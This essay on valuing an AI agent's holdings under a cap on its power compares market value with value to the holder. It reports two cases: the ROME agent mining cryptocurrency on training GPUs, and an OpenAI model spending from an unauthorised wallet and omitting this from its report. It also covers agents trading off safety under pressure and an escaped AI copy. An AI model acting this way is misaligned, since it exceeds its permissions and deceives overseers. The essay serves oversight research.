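# Value to the holder versus exchange value when capping an AI agent's power

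## Why a cap on an AI agent's power needs a value for each asset

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching, writing and running code, sending messages and buying things, and that chooses each step based on the result of the last. A cap on an agent's power is a limit on its total holdings, measured in some unit. To apply the cap, someone has to assign a number to each asset the agent holds. The obvious choice is exchange value, roughly what the asset would sell for. Another is value to the holder, which is what the asset is worth to a particular owner given its aims, skills and other assets. The two are often close, but when they differ, a cap based on exchange value may permit an agent to hold assets that would sell for little but let it do a great deal.

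According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually build an agent by connecting a general-purpose AI model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The tools and the connecting code are together called scaffolding. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the system plans and acts with much less human help than earlier software needed. The popular agent Manus, for example, searches the web, develops software and makes online purchases.

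What an agent can do depends only partly on its model. A model with a company's payment account can do things that the same model with a browser and no money can't. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for the tools an agent has, the permissions it holds and the systems it can talk to. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes an agent from an ordinary software process, which executes a program. An agent works out and revises its own course of action under limits of information, resources, authority and time. Outsiders can't easily rewrite an agent's reasoning, but they can often grant or withhold its resources and authority.

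### Why less to work with means less power

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the fullest argument that these limits bind every agent, a claim it calls the resource constraint thesis. The argument starts from the premise that an agent, almost by definition, behaves in ways that promote some goal, and promoting a goal takes resources. A system running a vending machine needs stock and will find more stock useful. Something similar holds for a system that manages a factory's inventory or looks for new drugs.

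The paper also counts permissions and rights as resources, because access to a restricted activity helps an agent as surely as money does. For example, only accredited investors may buy into certain private offerings, only a licence holder may operate heavy machinery, and a company needs permission to use another's trademark. A login to someone else's computer system fits this broader definition well.

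Compute, the processing power that AI systems run on, gets separate treatment. An agent cannot act without it, and with more of it the agent can run more copies of itself, reason for longer and keep more in memory. Arbel and colleagues compare compute with food. People also cannot function without food, but extra meals add very little to their ability to think.

From this they conclude that whoever controls an agent's resources has leverage over what it does. They propose using that leverage through a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. If an A-corp caused harm, a court could take its property, leaving the AIs in charge with less to pursue their goals. A cap would rely on the same need for resources, but it would limit what an agent holds before anything goes wrong. This is an inference from their argument, and it also assumes that an agent with fewer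 resources can do less.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, offers a way to make the premise fairly exact by treating power as the number of options open to an agent. If one agent can reach every outcome in a set A, and a second can reach all of those and more in a larger set B, then for any goal the best outcome in B is at least as good as the best outcome in A, because the second agent can ignore the extra options. This argument doesn't show *how much* better the second agent can do. It may do no better at all, as when an agent that only needs to send one letter is given a warehouse of processors.

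Which assets widen an agent's options is an empirical question. Carlsmith lists money, material goods, compute, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence as useful for a very wide range of objectives. The same list is part of a more contested claim, that capable agents with flawed goals will tend to seek such things. Carlsmith describes a possible exception, an electrical-grid system that wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns and never considers seeking control of anything else. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise hold that not every capable AI must seek power, and that extra resources become useful to an agent only in some systems and under some constraints.

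A cap makes sense even without the contested claim that AI agents tend to seek power. If an agent never tries to acquire anything, people may still give it money and access one task at a time until it could do serious damage by mistake.

### Limiting holdings when nobody knows the goals

The case for capping an AI agent's holdings is that its overseer doesn't know what its goals are. If the overseer knew them and had good reason to trust them, a cap would be mostly a nuisance. Arbel and colleagues write that an agent's working goals come from its training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and the memories it has built up, and that no human fully controls or observes that mixture. Watching the agent helps only so much, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Researchers also can't yet read the goals off the model's internal numbers.

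Control over resources gets round some of this ignorance. In the A-corp scheme, courts would not need to know what the AIs inside an entity prefer, or even how many of them there are. A cap shares that advantage. Bank balances, compute quotas and lists of permissions are records that somebody other than the agent usually keeps. (A cap does need some ruling on what counts as *one* agent. Otherwise a system could split into ten copies, each with a full allowance. The A-corp is one candidate for the thing to which a limit would attach.)

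Two other proposals also aim to avoid relying on trust in the agent's goals, but they would restrict the system itself rather than the assets it holds. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a forum post, proposes bounds on a system's capabilities along several dimensions, meant to hold even if the system is scheming against its overseers. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) argues for legal limits on a measured "agency level", by analogy with emission standards.

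The security principle of least privilege is closer to a power cap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as giving an agent only the minimum capabilities that its current task needs, and adjusting them as the task changes. China's industry ministry goes further and recommends that those who deploy agents not let them use administrator privileges. Applying least privilege means judging each permission separately, which requires knowing the task. A cap applies to the agent's total power, so it could catch an accumulation of permissions that each seemed reasonable when granted, which is a reason to use both.

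Lowering a cap may also make an agent less safe. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) studies agents that face small budgets, close deadlines and unreliable tools. In its central example, an agent gets a harmless request but, under urgency and with no resources left to finish the job, gives up safety to reach the goal. An agent that can't finish its task within the rules may break them to finish it, and a cap that overvalues harmless assets would cause that shortage for no benefit.

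### From separate limits to one sum

The simplest cap covers one resource. Keep the Future Human, a site arguing for limits on advanced AI, proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network because, it argues, compute is far easier to control than the properties of complex software. That proposal concerns building AI models. An agent already at work can get around a limit on one resource by using another. For example, if an overseer allows an agent 1,000 hours of processor time a month but doesn't limit its spending, the agent can pay an outside firm to do the computing.

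An agent can also turn other assets into money. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that an agent called ROME took graphics processors meant for its own training and used them to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to. A limit on ROME's money alone would have left it with a way to get more. Watson's *Beyond Compute* argues that, in AI governance generally, measures of computing power miss other sources of capability, such as scaffolding and groups of agents working together. Watson treats these as weighted factors, which raises the question of where the weights come from.

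An overseer could set a separate limit for every resource. In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026) recommends something similar for agents in everyday use, replacing yes-or-no permissions with budgets that account for quantity, speed and how easily someone can reverse a mistake. Separate limits work well against separate dangers, but they are a clumsy way to limit overall power. One agent can stay just under every limit and still hold a lot of power in total, while another exceeds its compute limit because its job needs a lot of compute, even though it needs nothing else.

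Hence the attraction of a common unit. If *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the numbers given to the agent's assets, and *L* is the limit, the rule becomes:

*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ ≤ *L*

Money is the natural unit because it gives equal weight to holdings that can be exchanged for each other. Suppose an hour of processor time costs $3 and resells for $3. An agent with $3,000 and an agent with 1,000 hours can each reach the other's position with one trade, so it would be odd to count them differently. Weighting assets by anything other than market price would also leave a loophole. If the rule counted processor time at half its price, an agent at its limit could make room by spending cash on processor time. With market prices as the weights, trading at those prices never changes the total.

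That argument depends on the agent being able to buy and sell the asset freely at its price. Many useful things don't meet this condition, such as a permission that names one holder, a person's trust, or a dataset cleaned up for a single purpose. Even when trade is free, an agent that spends $2,000 on a dataset has the same total as before, though it may now be able to do something it couldn't do previously.

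The sum therefore limits power only if the number given to each asset tracks what the agent can do with it. This can be called enabled capability, meaning what the holder could do with the asset but not without it, whether or not it plans to. An asset that is useless to the agent but counted at a high price uses up room under the cap and shuts out tools the agent needs. If a useful asset counts as zero, the agent can collect as many of that kind as it can get without raising the total, so the cap doesn't limit that class of asset at all.

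Useful things can have a zero price in practice. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a case from June 2026. An internal OpenAI research model was assigned to update a trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Running code there requires a fee in test tokens, which have no cash value. The model had no tokens and no permission to spend any, and its attempts to get free ones failed. It then paid the fees from a wallet it had no authority to use. According to its logs, it considered whether it had permission and justified going ahead partly because the tokens had no cash value. It finished the task but left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out only in September, during an audit.

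The stakes were tiny, and OpenAI was worried that the model had substituted its own judgement of likely harm for the account holder's permission. The case matters for a cap because an appraiser would have valued the tokens at almost nothing, yet the agent used them to finish a task it had been stuck on.

### An agent that passes

In a hypothetical case, an agent operates under a $50,000 cap and holds some cash, a dataset with a modest resale price, and an administrator's login to a supplier's computer system. The login has no lawful sale price, so an appraiser who goes by prices would value it at zero.

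| Asset | Amount counted |
|---|---|
| Cash | $10,000 |
| Dataset | $2,000 |
| Administrator's login | $0 |
| **Total** | **$12,000** |

The agent passes with $38,000 to spare.

An agent can hold an asset, in the sense used here, without legally owning it. For example, it can use a login no matter who owns the system behind it. A cap can therefore leave aside the dispute over whether an AI agent could own anything. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* mentions bills in several US states to bar AI from legal personhood, and a proposal by President Milei of Argentina to let agents own and manage their own corporations.

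Even a careful appraiser would put the login's price at zero, partly because of good security practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that an agent's credentials be limited in scope and time, and that the agent be unable to transfer them. An agent can't sell a login it can't transfer, but it can still use the login to get into the supplier's system.

A second agent with no login but another $45,000 in cash has a total of $57,000, so it fails. It isn't obviously the more worrying of the two. The first agent's total is $12,000 whatever the login controls. Valuing the login at zero may be about right if the supplier's system holds a stationery catalogue and the supplier's staff check every change, but it seems badly wrong if the system releases shipments of medicine to hospitals and nobody looks at it over the weekend.

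## What an asset would sell for and what it is worth to its owner

In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith distinguished a thing's value in exchange (what it will buy) from its value in use (how useful it is). Water has a very high value in use because people die without it, yet it sells for little, while diamonds, which mostly serve as adornment, sell for a great deal. *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making* (Lozada, 2024) describes how value in use largely dropped out of economics in the twentieth century. By 1959, when Gérard Debreu published *Theory of Value*, readers would not have expected a book with that title to be about value in use.

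Valuers, accountants and judges kept the distinction between what an asset would sell for and what it is worth to its owner because they often have to say which of the two a figure represents. Their definitions are useful for capping an AI agent's power because they specify which facts about an owner may affect the figure.

### Market value and the missing owner

The International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC), a non-profit, writes rules for professional valuers. Its *International Valuation Standards* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, defines market value as an estimate of what an asset should sell for on a given date. The estimate assumes that the asset has been properly marketed and that the buyer and seller are unrelated, willing, informed, prudent and free of compulsion.

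Market value assumes a hypothetical seller, so the valuer ignores the real owner's circumstances. The valuer must also exclude "any element of value available only to a specific owner or purchaser". The IVSC explains that the definition assumes a willing buyer but not a specific one.

The standards list five examples of such entity-specific factors, and the IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft*, a proposed revision from 2026, keeps them:

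- value that an owner gains or loses by building up a portfolio of similar assets
- unique synergies with other things the owner has
- legal rights or restrictions that apply only to that owner
- tax benefits or burdens that only that owner has
- an ability to exploit the asset that nobody else has

The last item comes closest to the worry about AI agents. Suppose an agent can understand a badly documented dataset that no other buyer can. A valuer who follows the standards will exclude all the value this skill adds from the dataset's market value.

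Market value does include advantages that buyers in general share. For example, if an asset normally sells as part of a group, any buyer gets the benefits of owning the whole group, and the IVSC doesn't treat those benefits as specific to one owner. Similarly, if many agents learned to read the dataset, their bids would raise its price, and its market value would begin to reflect the skill.

The standards have a separate term, investment value or worth, for the value of an asset to a particular owner or prospective owner, given that owner's investment or operational objectives. The valuer doesn't assume a sale and should take entity-specific factors into account. Investment value may still equal the sale price. The IVSC gives investment decisions and performance reviews as typical uses. In both cases the client usually knows its own objectives and wants a true answer, but an overseer valuing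 an agent's assets can't count on either.

Synergistic value arises when assets are worth more together than apart. In a hypothetical example, a file of customer names and a file of purchase histories might sell for $1,000 each, but for $5,000 as a matched pair. Some countries call the extra $3,000 marriage value. If only one buyer can match the files, synergistic value differs from market value, and a cap that adds up market values would count that buyer's pair as $2,000.

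Under the standards, the valuer has to pick a basis of value that suits the intended use, which need not be market value. The standards also define an asset as a *right* to an economic benefit, so a login that an agent uses without permission might not count as an asset, even though a cap on the agent's power would have to count it.

### Fair value and the best lawful use

Company accounts use fair value, which is similar to market value. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes accounting rules that most countries require or permit. The IASB's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* defines fair value as the price a seller would receive for an asset in an orderly transaction between market participants on the measurement date. Market participants are typical informed buyers and sellers. Fair value is based on their assumptions instead of the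 owner's, so it doesn't matter whether the company intends to keep the asset.

For assets such as land, machines and software, fair value reflects the highest and best use. This is the use by market participants that would make the asset worth most, as long as that use is physically possible, legally permissible and financially feasible. If a company runs a car park on land where a buyer could lawfully and profitably build flats, the fair value of the land reflects its worth as a site for flats.

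This has an advantage for a cap, because an agent couldn't lower the figure by promising to use an asset modestly. The standard applies even to assets left idle. If a firm buys an intangible asset only to keep others from using it, paragraph 30 still requires the firm to measure it as if market participants would put it to its best use. Similarly, an agent that bought scarce processor time and left it unused would have to count it at full price. Shutting rivals out might be worth far more to the agent than that price, but fair value would include the extra value only to the extent that other buyers could gain in the same way.

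Highest and best use is narrower than it sounds, though. The legal test takes account of restrictions that market participants would consider, and the financial test requires that a use earn them an adequate return. A use that is illegal or loses money adds nothing to the price. In the earlier example of a login that controls shipments of medicine, no law-abiding buyer would pay extra for the power to cancel them. Even if the login were for sale, its fair value would leave out that power, which is what an overseer worries about most.

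The IASB's rule also lets a company presume that its current use of an asset is the highest and best use unless market or other factors suggest otherwise. This seems sensible for a factory, but an overseer who applied it to an agent that had so far used a powerful tool only for trivial jobs would base the tool's value on those jobs.

### Why the law pays only for what an owner could transfer

When a government takes private property, it has to decide whether to pay what the property would sell for or what it was worth to its owner. The leading American discussion comes from a dispute over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska. The US Army took over the company's plant in November 1942 and ran it for military personnel. The company had no other way to serve its customers, so it suspended business until the Army returned the plant in March 1946. A jury awarded it $70,000 a year in rent, plus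 about $46,000 for damage beyond ordinary wear. The company also wanted payment for its "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and its hold on those customers' business.

The US Constitution requires "just compensation" for property taken for public use. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for a 5–4 Supreme Court majority that this covers only value that can pass from one owner to another. Frankfurter accepted that value comes from people's needs and attitudes, and that a thing may be worth much more to its owner than to anyone else. But he reasoned that most things are in general demand, which gives them a value with "an external validity" that makes it a fair measure of what the public owes. Since all property can be taken for the common good, he considered an owner's loss from a unique need or a personal attachment part of "the burden of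 common citizenship". The majority also refused to measure compensation by what the government gained, which may have nothing to do with what the owner lost.

Transferable value can still be intangible. A buyer of the laundry might well have paid for its loyal customers, and the Army's temporary occupation had left the company unable to serve them and realistically unable to sell its trade routes. The majority therefore sent the case back to a lower court to determine what transferable value, if any, the routes had. Justice William Douglas dissented, objecting that the routes were useless to the Army, which never used them.

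The majority also conceded that some property sells too rarely to have a market price. A court may then use other evidence, including the property's value to its owner, to estimate what other potential owners would pay. Compensation still covers only this transferable value.

Frankfurter's opinion gives two reasons for preferring transferable value, and only one applies to a cap. An overseer, like a court, would want a figure that outsiders can check without relying on the holder's word. The reason about common citizenship doesn't apply, because it concerns who should bear the loss when the figure is too low. The owner bears that loss in a taking, but under a cap, a figure that is too low lets the agent keep more power than the limit was meant to allow, and other people bear the risk.

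### Recoverable amount: keep it or sell it

Accountants use an owner-specific value when they check whether a company's books overstate its assets. The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004) defines value in use as the present value of the future cash flows the company expects from an asset. Present value counts money due later for less than money today. Unlike fair value, value in use can include synergies with the company's other assets and legal rights that only the company has. It depends largely on the company's own forecasts.

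The books may not show an asset at more than its recoverable amount, which is the higher of two figures: its fair value less the costs of disposal, and its value in use. If *S* is the sale price, *c* the cost of selling and *U* the planned-use value, meaning the money value of the uses that the holder intends, then:

recoverable amount = max(*S* − *c*, *U*)

The IASB's *Basis for Conclusions on IAS 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004), which reproduces the reasoning of the board's predecessor, explains why the higher figure is used. A rational company that finds an asset has lost value will either sell it or keep using it, whichever brings in more.

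In one example, a company bought its headquarters building for 2,000 units of currency. The property market has since collapsed, and the building would now sell for only 1,000. It is recorded in the company's books at 1,500, has 30 years of useful life left, and still meets the company's needs. Some commentators on the draft standard thought the company should write the building down to 1,000. The predecessor board disagreed, because the company wouldn't sell at that price and the business as a whole was not impaired.

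Those who wanted to use only fair value reasonably argued that a company's estimate of its own future cash flows is subjective and that some companies may abuse it, whereas market prices reflect many people's judgement. The predecessor board replied that a company may know more than the market does about an asset, or may plan to use it in a way the market hasn't thought of. It added safeguards against unjustified estimates, such as giving more weight to external evidence. Companies would usually be tempted to overstate an asset's value to avoid reporting a loss, whereas an agent under a cap would be tempted to understate it to stay within the cap.

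Sometimes accountants can't find an owner-specific value for a single asset. The IASB describes a mining company with a private railway serving its mine. The railway would sell only for scrap, but it is probably worth something quite different to the company. Because it earns no money separately from the mine, the company has to value the mine as a whole. The same problem would arise with a cap that adds up an agent's assets one at a time, because many of an agent's tools do nothing alone.

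Some assets, such as equipment that a public body uses to provide a free service, earn no cash even as part of a group. For these, *Amendments to IPSAS Standards* (2025), from IPSASB, the board that writes accounting rules for governments, sets a "recoverable service amount". This is the higher of fair value less costs to sell and current operational value, which relates to the service the asset provides. The comparison is still between selling and keeping, but the value of keeping no longer depends on income. Many of an agent's permissions are similar, since an agent may use them all day without earning anything.

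### A floor but no ceiling

A holder that can sell an asset can turn it into cash equal to its net sale price, *S* − *c*. If the holder can also spend that cash, the asset is worth at least that much to it, whatever else it might do with the asset. Carlsmith's argument that extra options can't make an agent's best outcome worse uses the same reasoning.

An asset can be worth more to its holder than it would sell for, because *S* depends on what other people would pay and *U* depends on what this holder can do. The company in the headquarters example would not have accepted 1,000 for its building. When a sensible owner keeps something it could easily sell, that is some evidence that the thing is worth more to the owner than the net price. An overseer should probably expect sale prices to understate, on average, the value of the assets that a competent agent chooses to keep.

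An asset's sale price sets a floor on its value to the holder only if the holder can sell it. A fair value appraisal doesn't establish that, because the IASB has the appraiser assume a sale even if there is no observable market or the company can't sell the asset on the measurement date. So an appraiser could value a machine at $40,000 even though the agent holding it has no authority to sell it and hardly any use for it. The machine might then be worth almost nothing to the agent, and a cap based on the appraisal would overstate the agent's power.

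Fair value is calculated without deducting transaction costs, so it is slightly above the floor for most assets and well above it for anything that needs lawyers, brokers or months of negotiation to sell.

### Deprival value and cheap replacements

James Bonbright, whose book *The Valuation of Property* (1937) Frankfurter cited in the laundry case, approached value to the owner from the other direction, by asking what the owner would lose if deprived of the asset. An owner who can buy an equivalent loses no more than the cost of doing so. With *R* as the replacement cost, the usual formula is:

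deprival value = min(*R*, max(*S* − *c*, *U*))

The following figures are invented. The dataset, the processor time and the login are like those in the earlier examples.

| Asset | Net sale price (*S* − *c*) | Planned-use value (*U*) | Replacement cost (*R*) | Recoverable amount | Deprival value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | $1,800 | $9,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| 1,000 processor hours | $3,000 | $2,500 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
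| Administrator's login | $0 | $400 | $50 | $400 | $50 |

The agent expects to make $9,000 from the dataset, but it could buy another for $3,000, so it would lose only $3,000 if it lost the dataset. Selling the processor time would earn the agent slightly more than using it as planned. The agent can't sell the login. It uses the login to look up stock levels, which saves $400, and the supplier would issue a new one for $50 worth of paperwork.

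Deprival value is a poor guide to an agent's power, though an insurer might find it useful. The login has a deprival value of $50 whether it opens a stationery catalogue or the controls for a hospital's medicine supply. If the supplier makes the login easier to replace, its deprival value falls, but the agent can still do just as much with it.

The $50 the agent would spend to replace the login is a reasonable measure of what an overseer would achieve by confiscating that login and doing nothing else. The agent's cash and its standing with the supplier already give it nearly everything the login does, so losing the login would hardly weaken it. But $50 is a much less convincing measure of the agent's power. If all of an agent's important tools were cheap to replace, their deprival values would add up to very little, and the agent would pass almost any cap while holding all of them. An overseer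 can also usually stop the agent from getting a replacement, in which case the login matters a great deal.

The IASB's predecessor rejected a similar idea for company accounts. Some people had argued that replacement cost should cap an asset's recoverable amount, because an asset can't be worth more to a business than the business would pay for it. The IASB records the reply that replacement cost measures what an asset costs, not the future benefits its owner can recover from it.

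What the owner *would pay* is a doubtful measure for another reason, which is that it is limited by what the owner has. Lozada defines the value of a gain both as the most someone would give up to get it and as the least they would accept to go without it. The two amounts can differ a lot, partly because of this limit, so Lozada prefers the phrase "willingness and ability to pay". An agent with $500 can't offer more than $500 for the medicine login, however much it could do with it, but it might turn down $1 million to go without it.

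### What the holder plans and what it could do

Recoverable amount and deprival value both depend on *U*, which counts only the uses the holder intends. Enabled capability also includes uses the holder doesn't intend. The agent with the login plans only to check stock levels, so *U* is $400. If the login also lets it cancel shipments, its enabled capability includes that too.

The IASB tells companies to estimate an asset's value in use based on its current condition, leaving out any benefits of improving the asset or of a restructuring to which the company isn't yet committed. If a company could double a machine's output by reorganising its factory, the extra output adds nothing to the machine's value in use until the company commits to the reorganisation. This rule makes sense in accounts, where managers might otherwise use hopeful plans to justify an inflated figure. But an AI agent might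 reorganise its work in minutes, so an estimate that left out the gains until the agent committed could be corrected too late to be useful.

An appraiser might include every use available to the holder and weight each by its probability. That would make *U* a better estimate of value to the holder, but it would still give almost no weight to a use that seemed very unlikely. To judge which uses are unlikely, the appraiser would also need to know the agent's goals, which the overseer doesn't know. Enabled capability counts even an unlikely use in full if the agent is able to carry it out.

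Planned-use value can also be higher than enabled capability, even when it is worked out honestly from the agent's intentions. For example, an agent that overrates its own skill may expect to make $9,000 from a dataset it can't use.

Exchange value has one thing in common with enabled capability, since neither depends on what the holder intends. They differ in whose abilities they assume and in which uses they count:

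| Measure | Whose skills and other assets | Which uses count |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange value | A typical buyer's | The most valuable use that is lawful and pays |
| Planned-use value | The holder's | The uses the holder intends |
| Enabled capability | The holder's | Every use open to the holder |

The IVSC defines no basis of value that matches the last row. Investment value comes closest, but it starts from the owner's objectives.

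Enabled capability is the difference between what the holder can do with the asset and what it can do with neither the asset nor a replacement. If replacements were allowed, the medicine login would enable nothing, because the agent could replace it for $50. Duplicates cause a similar problem. An agent with two logins to the same system can lose either one and still do everything it could before, so each login seems to enable nothing when valued alone. An appraiser would have to value the two together, much as the mining company has to value its railway with the mine.

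## Why the two values come apart for an AI agent

The sale price of a bag of cement or a share in a large company is usually close to its value to the holder, but many of the things an AI agent holds are less ordinary, so the two values can differ more.

### Buyers who can't use an asset, or won't

Suppose a company wants to sell 40,000 overdue debts of $3 each, and every debtor would pay if asked. (These numbers are invented.) Asking costs a firm with human staff $10 per debt, so no such firm wants them, and they sell for almost nothing. An agent that can send and track each letter for 20 cents would clear $2.80 per debt, or $112,000 in total. As long as only one agent can do this, market value leaves out the $112,000, because valuers ignore abilities that are unique to one owner.

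Complementary assets have the same effect. Recordings of a factory's machines are of little use to most buyers, but an agent that already holds the factory's repair logs can match the two and learn which machines are about to fail. Under the IVSC's standards, a valuer may treat other buyers as sharing such a gain if theirs would be about as large, however they would achieve it. If film studios wanted the recordings for sound effects and would pay as much as the agent gains from them, the price would equal the agent's gain in dollars, even though the studios couldn't tell which machines were about to fail.

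Other buyers may be able to use an asset in a way the law forbids, but its market value reflects only lawful uses, with some allowance for the chance that the law will change. For example, a list of elderly customers' phone numbers has a modest price as a marketing list, but someone willing to defraud those customers could get far more out of it. Market value also excludes some lawful uses, because respectable buyers won't pay for a use that would disgrace them.

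### Assets nobody can buy and effects nobody pays for

Some of an AI agent's assets have no sale price but may still bring in money. A hospital that lets an agent schedule its operating theatres won't let the agent sell that authority, but the agent could take a bribe to give a patient an earlier operation. An agent also can't sell its good record with a supplier, or a busy manager's habit of approving whatever it recommends.

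Other assets have effects that bring nobody any revenue. Suppose a volunteer-run forum with two million readers and no advertisements lets an agent choose which post appears at the top. The agent earns nothing from this, but it may change what many readers believe about a vaccine or an election. A buyer interested only in profit would pay nothing for that power.

Prices also leave out losses that fall on other people. A pump's price doesn't reflect the damage it could do by flooding a neighbour's field, but an overseer who wants to limit an agent's power has good reason to consider that damage.

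### The part of the value that a buyer keeps

Even when a use is lawful and profitable and the asset is easy to transfer, a buyer seldom pays all that the asset is worth to it. In the example of the overdue debts, suppose a second agent can also collect them, but at a cost of $1 each. It would bid up to $80,000. The first agent can win by bidding slightly more, and it keeps about $32,000 of the $112,000. If *v*₁ is what the asset is worth to the best-placed buyer and *v*₂ is what it is worth to the runner-up, an open auction should end near *v*₂, so:

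buyer's surplus ≈ *v*₁ − *v*₂

This surplus is consistent with the definition of market value, since the IVSC assumes a buyer who "would not pay a higher price than the market requires". The IVSC also defines an "equitable value", a price that is fair between two identified parties given what each stands to gain. That price could include some of the surplus, but an appraiser could find it only by knowing what the agent stood to gain.

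When a good sells by the unit, its price can also understate its value to the agent. An hour of processor time might save an agent $500 on one job and $3 on each of many others. If the going rate is $3 an hour, the agent pays only $3 for the hour that saves it $500. An overseer can use the price to estimate what the agent's last hour is worth, but the first few hours may be worth far more. A small stock of something cheap may therefore give an agent most of the power that a large stock would.

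Supply also keeps some prices down. The IVSC's cost approach rests on the principle that a buyer will pay no more for an asset than the cost of getting an equally useful one. So anything people can cheaply make more of, such as free software, will stay cheap even if its holders couldn't manage without it.

### Wouldn't buyers bid the price up?

An economist might object that an asset can't stay priced far below its usefulness for long, because informed buyers would compete for it until the price matched.

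*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman 2021) quotes a related argument by Paul Christiano about whole AI systems. He argues that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly profitable to raise half as much to train one that would "merely radically transform" it. Xu and Shulman infer that investors who see this coming will bid up the price of hardware and researchers until a powerful model can return perhaps three times its training cost, but not thirty times. Even a factor of three matters for a cap, because an overseer who valued such a model at its training cost would count only a third of its value.

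For an ordinary asset, the objection seems to need six premises:

1. Buyers know what the asset can do.
2. Several buyers could use it about equally well, and they have the money to bid.
3. The use is lawful, and the buyers are willing to go through with it.
4. The use brings in money, or the buyers would pay for its effects anyway.
5. The holder can sell the asset, and a buyer can sell it on.
6. Nobody can cheaply make more of it.

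When all six hold, the price should come close to what the asset is worth to any of the able buyers. If a rival that could also collect the debts for 20 cents each joined the auction, the price would rise to about $112,000 and the surplus would vanish. How well the premises hold varies a lot between kinds of asset:

| Asset | Equally able buyers | Lawful use | Gains in money | Free resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
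| Ordinary compute | Many | Mostly | Mostly | Usually |
| Data | Depends on what else each buyer holds | Privacy law and licences rule out many uses | Sometimes | Licences often forbid it |
| Access | Only those the system's owner admits | Only what the owner permits | Often none | Rarely |
| Influence | Few, since trust attaches to one party | Bribery and fraud don't count | Often none | Mainly advertising space |

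The objection succeeds, or nearly does, for ordinary compute, because many buyers can use it well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from a leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers. In March 2026, 22 points separated the first and fourth of the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the first model's answer to the fourth's about 53% of the time. These votes are weaker evidence about long jobs, where the gap may be wider, but leads tend not to last long. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

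Holders of compute can also resell it. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes startups doing this through brokers. Prices respond to demand, as the objection predicts. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, rented for $2.69 an hour in early August 2026 and $3.28 an hour one month later. Firms that couldn't get enough newer chips had turned to the H100, raising the price of a four-year-old chip that would normally be losing value.

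The price of an hour of compute varies. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on a research assistant for scientists, reports that specialist providers charged about $2 to $3.50 an hour for an H100 in September 2026, while the large cloud companies charged $7 to $11. The research group paid nothing directly because a grant funded its allocation. If the terms of such an allocation forbid resale, its sale price is zero, though the chip does the same work.

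The objection is weaker for data. Buyers differ in what they could combine a dataset with, and they can't fully judge it until they have seen it, and by then they may no longer need to pay. A seller can also copy data for almost nothing, so it will often sell to many buyers at one list price, and each buyer keeps whatever the data is worth to it above that price. The objection is stronger when a seller can offer only one buyer an exclusive right to data that many firms could use equally well.

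Most access rights can't be resold, and the system's owner decides who may have them. There is no market for a login that names one agent, for example. Rights to use radio frequencies are an exception, because some governments auction them and let the winners trade them. Their price may be a fair guide to what a telephone company can earn from them.

An agent can gain influence by buying attention through advertising. Because advertisers compete for space, the price of that space should reflect what it typically earns them. But an official's trust in a particular agent isn't for sale and can't be transferred to a rival that would value it just as highly.

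All this assumes that an agent has to buy what it wants. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses a model in which stronger agents take resources from weaker ones. The AI starts with nothing, so its starting wealth is zero at any set of prices and it would satisfy any cap on exchange value. But if it is stronger than every human and can always use more, the only equilibrium is one in which it takes everything.

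Gans then lets strength cost resources, and the amount the AI holds becomes important again. It has to take enough from weak agents to afford the strength to take from the next strongest. A cap that kept its resources below the cost of the next step should stop it there, though this is an inference and not a result in the paper. (Gans's own conclusion is more reassuring. Under certain assumptions about how AIs improve themselves, the AI wouldn't create a specialist in gaining power, because it couldn't control the specialist either.)

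### An escaped AI that has little cash

Xu and Shulman discuss an AI whose most valuable asset might not appear in its accounts. A company, Alpha, spends $1 trillion to train an AI, Alice, which copies itself onto the internet. Alpha has between 100 and 1,000,000 times as many resources as the escaped copy, so it may seem that the copy could catch up only if Alpha faced a very large "alignment tax", the extra cost of keeping its own copy of Alice under control.

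They compare Alice with an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's wealth. Even with twice the fund's yearly growth rate, they write, the employee would need 13 years to catch up. A commenter called Hoagy objected that if the fund earns 5% a year and the employee 10%, the answer is 189 years. (The exact figure is ln 10,000 ÷ ln(1.10/1.05), or about 198. Thirteen years is right only if the employee's wealth doubles every year relative to the fund's.)

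But the employee also knows the fund's secret trading strategies. Xu and Shulman suggest that these could put the employee's share of the fund's wealth closer to 10% than to 0.01%. A 10% share would be about $100 billion, a thousand times the employee's cash.

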